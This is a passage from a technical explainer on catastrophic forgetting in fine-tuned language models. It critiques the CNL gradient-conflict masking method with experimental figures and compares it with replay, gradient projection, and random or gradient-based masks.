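The researchers tested three Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on samples from four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, MedQA (medical exams), ARC-C (school science) and CommonsenseQA. The questions each model answered correctly served as its old material, and those it got wrong served as its new material.

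They report that 50% to 75% of weights conflict. In the Qwen models the share was 47% to 58%, close to what one would expect from two unrelated gradients, whose signs would differ about half the time. The size of the conflicts is more informative, because for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MMLU the negative products added up to −1,851 and the positive ones to only 692.

Some of that conflict may come from the way the researchers divided the questions. Making a model more confident in all its current answers would lower its loss on the old questions, which it gets right, and raise its loss on the ones it gets wrong. The gradients from the two groups would therefore partly oppose each other. The conflict might be smaller for new facts where the model gives no answer much probability.

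In many of the runs, ordinary fine-tuning forgot roughly as many questions as it learned. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, learned 168 MMLU questions and forgot 188. CNL learned at least as many questions as ordinary fine-tuning in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and forgot none. With Adam, Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 95.6% of the new MMLU questions under CNL and again forgot none. When the researchers merged the four datasets, ordinary fine-tuning forgot 91.7% of the old questions, while CNL forgot none and learned 95.7% of the new ones.

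These are impressive numbers, but the old questions in the test also determined the mask. At every step, CNL only allowed changes that would lower the average loss on those questions, so it was indirectly training on the test.

### Old questions that the mask never used

A fairer test on Qwen 2.5 1.5B used half of the old questions to compute the mask and the other half to measure forgetting. It also added replay, which mixes the half used for the mask into the training data.

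| | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.3% | 29.5% | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| Learned, replay | 23.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Learned, CNL | 26.4% | 34.5% | 35.8% | 54.0% |
| Forgotten, ordinary fine-tuning | 26.0% | 50.4% | 10.4% | 22.8% |
| Forgotten, replay | 14.4% | 20.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Forgotten, CNL | 10.9% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

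CNL no longer prevented all forgetting, but it reduced forgetting by 58% to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without reducing learning. The mask therefore protects questions it wasn't computed on. However, those questions came from the same dataset and were all multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mask based on medical exams would keep a model answering "Dublin".

The new learning also generalized poorly. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on half of the new questions and tested it on the rest. With CNL, the model corrected only 9.5% to 17.9% of its earlier mistakes on the untrained half. On a four-option question, switching from a wrong answer to another option at random would give the right answer a third of the time. The models may mostly have learned the answers to particular questions.

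None of these comparisons included a control that froze the same number of weights at random. To first order, a random mask reduces learning and forgetting by the same proportion, so a masked model should forget as much as an unmasked one that has learned the same amount. That makes it unlikely that CNL forgot nothing only because it trained fewer weights. But Aguilar's random masks did reduce forgetting at almost equal learning, so this argument can't replace the control.

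### Masking the update or training on the old data

CNL needs old examples, or a good substitute for them, throughout training. Anyone who has those examples could also train on them, which is called replay. Replay did worse than CNL in all four held-out tests, but it used the settings for ordinary fine-tuning and learned less than either of the other methods. A longer or better-tuned replay run might have learned more and forgotten less.

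In the three-weight example, replay with equal emphasis on old and new data would follow the sum of the two gradients, lowering the old loss by 0.001 and the new loss by 0.040. CNL would lower the old loss by 0.005 but the new loss by only 0.025. An engineer who wants to learn as much as possible without forgetting might prefer replay here.

Another alternative is to change the direction of the update without freezing anything. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) describes how to remove the part of the new gradient that affects the old loss:

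$$u = g^{\text{new}} - \frac{g^{\text{old}} \cdot g^{\text{new}}}{\lVert g^{\text{old}} \rVert^2}\; g^{\text{old}}$$

The result is perpendicular to the old gradient, so the old loss doesn't change to first order. In the example, $u$ is about $(0.60, -0.22, -0.09)$, and the new loss falls by 0.041. Projection allows helpful changes in one weight to offset harmful changes in another, whereas CNL blocks each harmful change separately.

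*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compares gradient signs weight by weight, as CNL does, to remove chosen material from a model and keep the rest. Its method, SAGO, moves a conflicting weight in the direction that suits the material to be kept, instead of freezing it. In the three-weight example, with equal emphasis on both gradients, this rule would lower the old loss by 0.030 but raise the new loss by 0.005, so stronger protection can prevent learning altogether.

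Riemer and colleagues had a different objection to methods that keep old and new learning apart. Examples can help each other only if they share weights, so reducing this sharing also reduces transfer. Their method combines replay with a training objective that encourages gradients from different examples to point the same way, which should make future conflicts rarer.

### Whether conflict predicts forgetting

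To test the formula, *Learning the Mechanism of Catastrophic Forgetting* took the old questions whose gradients conflicted with the new material overall and ranked them by how strong the conflict was. On MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen 2.5 1.5B forget 48.9% of the third of these questions with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of the third with the weakest. The gap was also large in most of the other 19 comparisons, but for Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

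Part of this gap may have a simpler explanation. The score multiplies the two gradients without correcting for their length, and questions the model barely gets right tend to have large gradients. Those questions would rank high and also be the easiest to forget, whatever the new material. Comparing questions with similar initial margins would separate this effect from that of gradient conflict.

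A much broader test found almost no relationship between gradient conflict and forgetting. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo 1B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on documents of the kind used in pretraining. The correlation between this rise and the product of the old and new gradients was 0.061. They also multiplied each old gradient by the actual change in the weights. This product should predict the rise almost perfectly if the first-order formula holds over a whole run, but its correlation with the rise was −0.003.

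Forgetting still followed a pattern. A statistical model with one number per document and one per task explained over half of the variation, which means some documents were vulnerable almost regardless of what the language model learned next. Jin and Ren used such patterns from earlier tasks to predict which documents a new task would make the language model forget. Replaying those documents more often reduced forgetting more than replaying random ones did, and required no gradient comparisons.

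The two studies measured different things. CNL's questions were short, and the old and new ones came from the same dataset, so their gradients probably had more in common than those of a web document and an instruction task. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) also found a clear relationship in a simple setting, where the gradients became more opposed and forgetting increased as the second task changed from a copy of the first to its exact opposite. But it treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic, not a full theory of forgetting.

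### From one step to a whole run

Su and Zhang's first-order model predicted how small weight changes would affect a fact's margin with a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of their preregistered predictions of forgetting over a run failed. In Qwen 3 0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had validated the model on. Effects stayed proportional to the size of the weight change throughout a 40-step run with plain gradient descent, but for only about ten steps with Adam.

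This is a serious problem for a conflict mask computed only once. It is less serious for CNL, which compares the gradients at the current weights, so the formula has to hold for only one step at a time. However, CNL must compute an extra gradient on the old material at every step. Refreshing the mask only occasionally, as Lin and colleagues do with their importance mask, would save computation, but the guarantee would have no support between refreshes.

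LoRA makes a one-time mask even less reliable. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the gradient for every weight in $A$ is zero at first. Under CNL's rule, a product of zero is collaborative, so a mask computed at that point would leave all of $A$ trainable, including weights that conflict as soon as $B$ changes.

A single step can also be too large. The next term in the approximation depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes:

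$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g^{\text{old}} \cdot u + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, u^{\top} H u$$

Here $u$ is the update direction and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the old loss. In the three-weight example, CNL trains only the first weight, which moves by 0.05 and should lower the old loss by 0.005. If the curvature for that weight is 10, the second term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0125$. The old loss therefore rises by 0.0075, although the two gradients agreed.

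At a minimum of the old loss, the old gradient is zero, so no weight conflicts and CNL would train all of them. The effect of a small step on the old loss then depends on curvature. If the weights don't interact and the old loss curves upwards for each of them, the old gradient would pull each weight back towards the minimum after one step. CNL would then freeze every weight that the new data was still pushing away, and learning would stop. Elastic weight consolidation suits this situation better, because its penalty approximates curvature and allows limited movement.

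The models in the CNL experiments were probably not close to such a minimum. A question counted as mastered once the model chose the right answer, even if it gave that answer only slightly more probability than the others. Facts that a model has learned thoroughly would be a harder test.

### Evidence from masks that ignore the sign

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, compared a mask based on gradient size with a random mask, a kind of control that the CNL comparisons lack. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with LoRA on code, medical, legal, maths and creative-writing data in turn. One mask restricted training to the 10% of weights in LoRA's $B$ matrices with the largest gradients on 64 general instructions, and the other to a random 10%. Both masks stayed fixed throughout.

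The loss on earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with the random one, and the random mask did better in all seven pairs of runs. About 80% of the gap came from the medical task. The model also fitted each new task more closely with the gradient mask, so it may have forgotten more because it learned more. Accuracy on the medical and legal questions didn't differ clearly between the two masks.

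These results make it harder to assume that any gradient-based choice of neurons must beat a random one. They aren't direct evidence against CNL, because the score didn't measure whether old and new gradients agreed.

Choosing neurons by importance can work well when a network has more units than it needs. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, analysed a two-layer network that learns one task in full and a second through LoRA. Freezing the hidden units that carried the first task most strongly greatly reduced forgetting, and the network could still learn the second task. They saw the same pattern in small image classifiers.

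Their theoretical network usually had twice as many hidden units as either task required, so the second task could use the other half. Each task also had its own output weights, and the first task's stayed frozen. In a language model, old and new facts share an output matrix and probably many hidden units, so importance alone is less likely to separate old facts from new ones cleanly.
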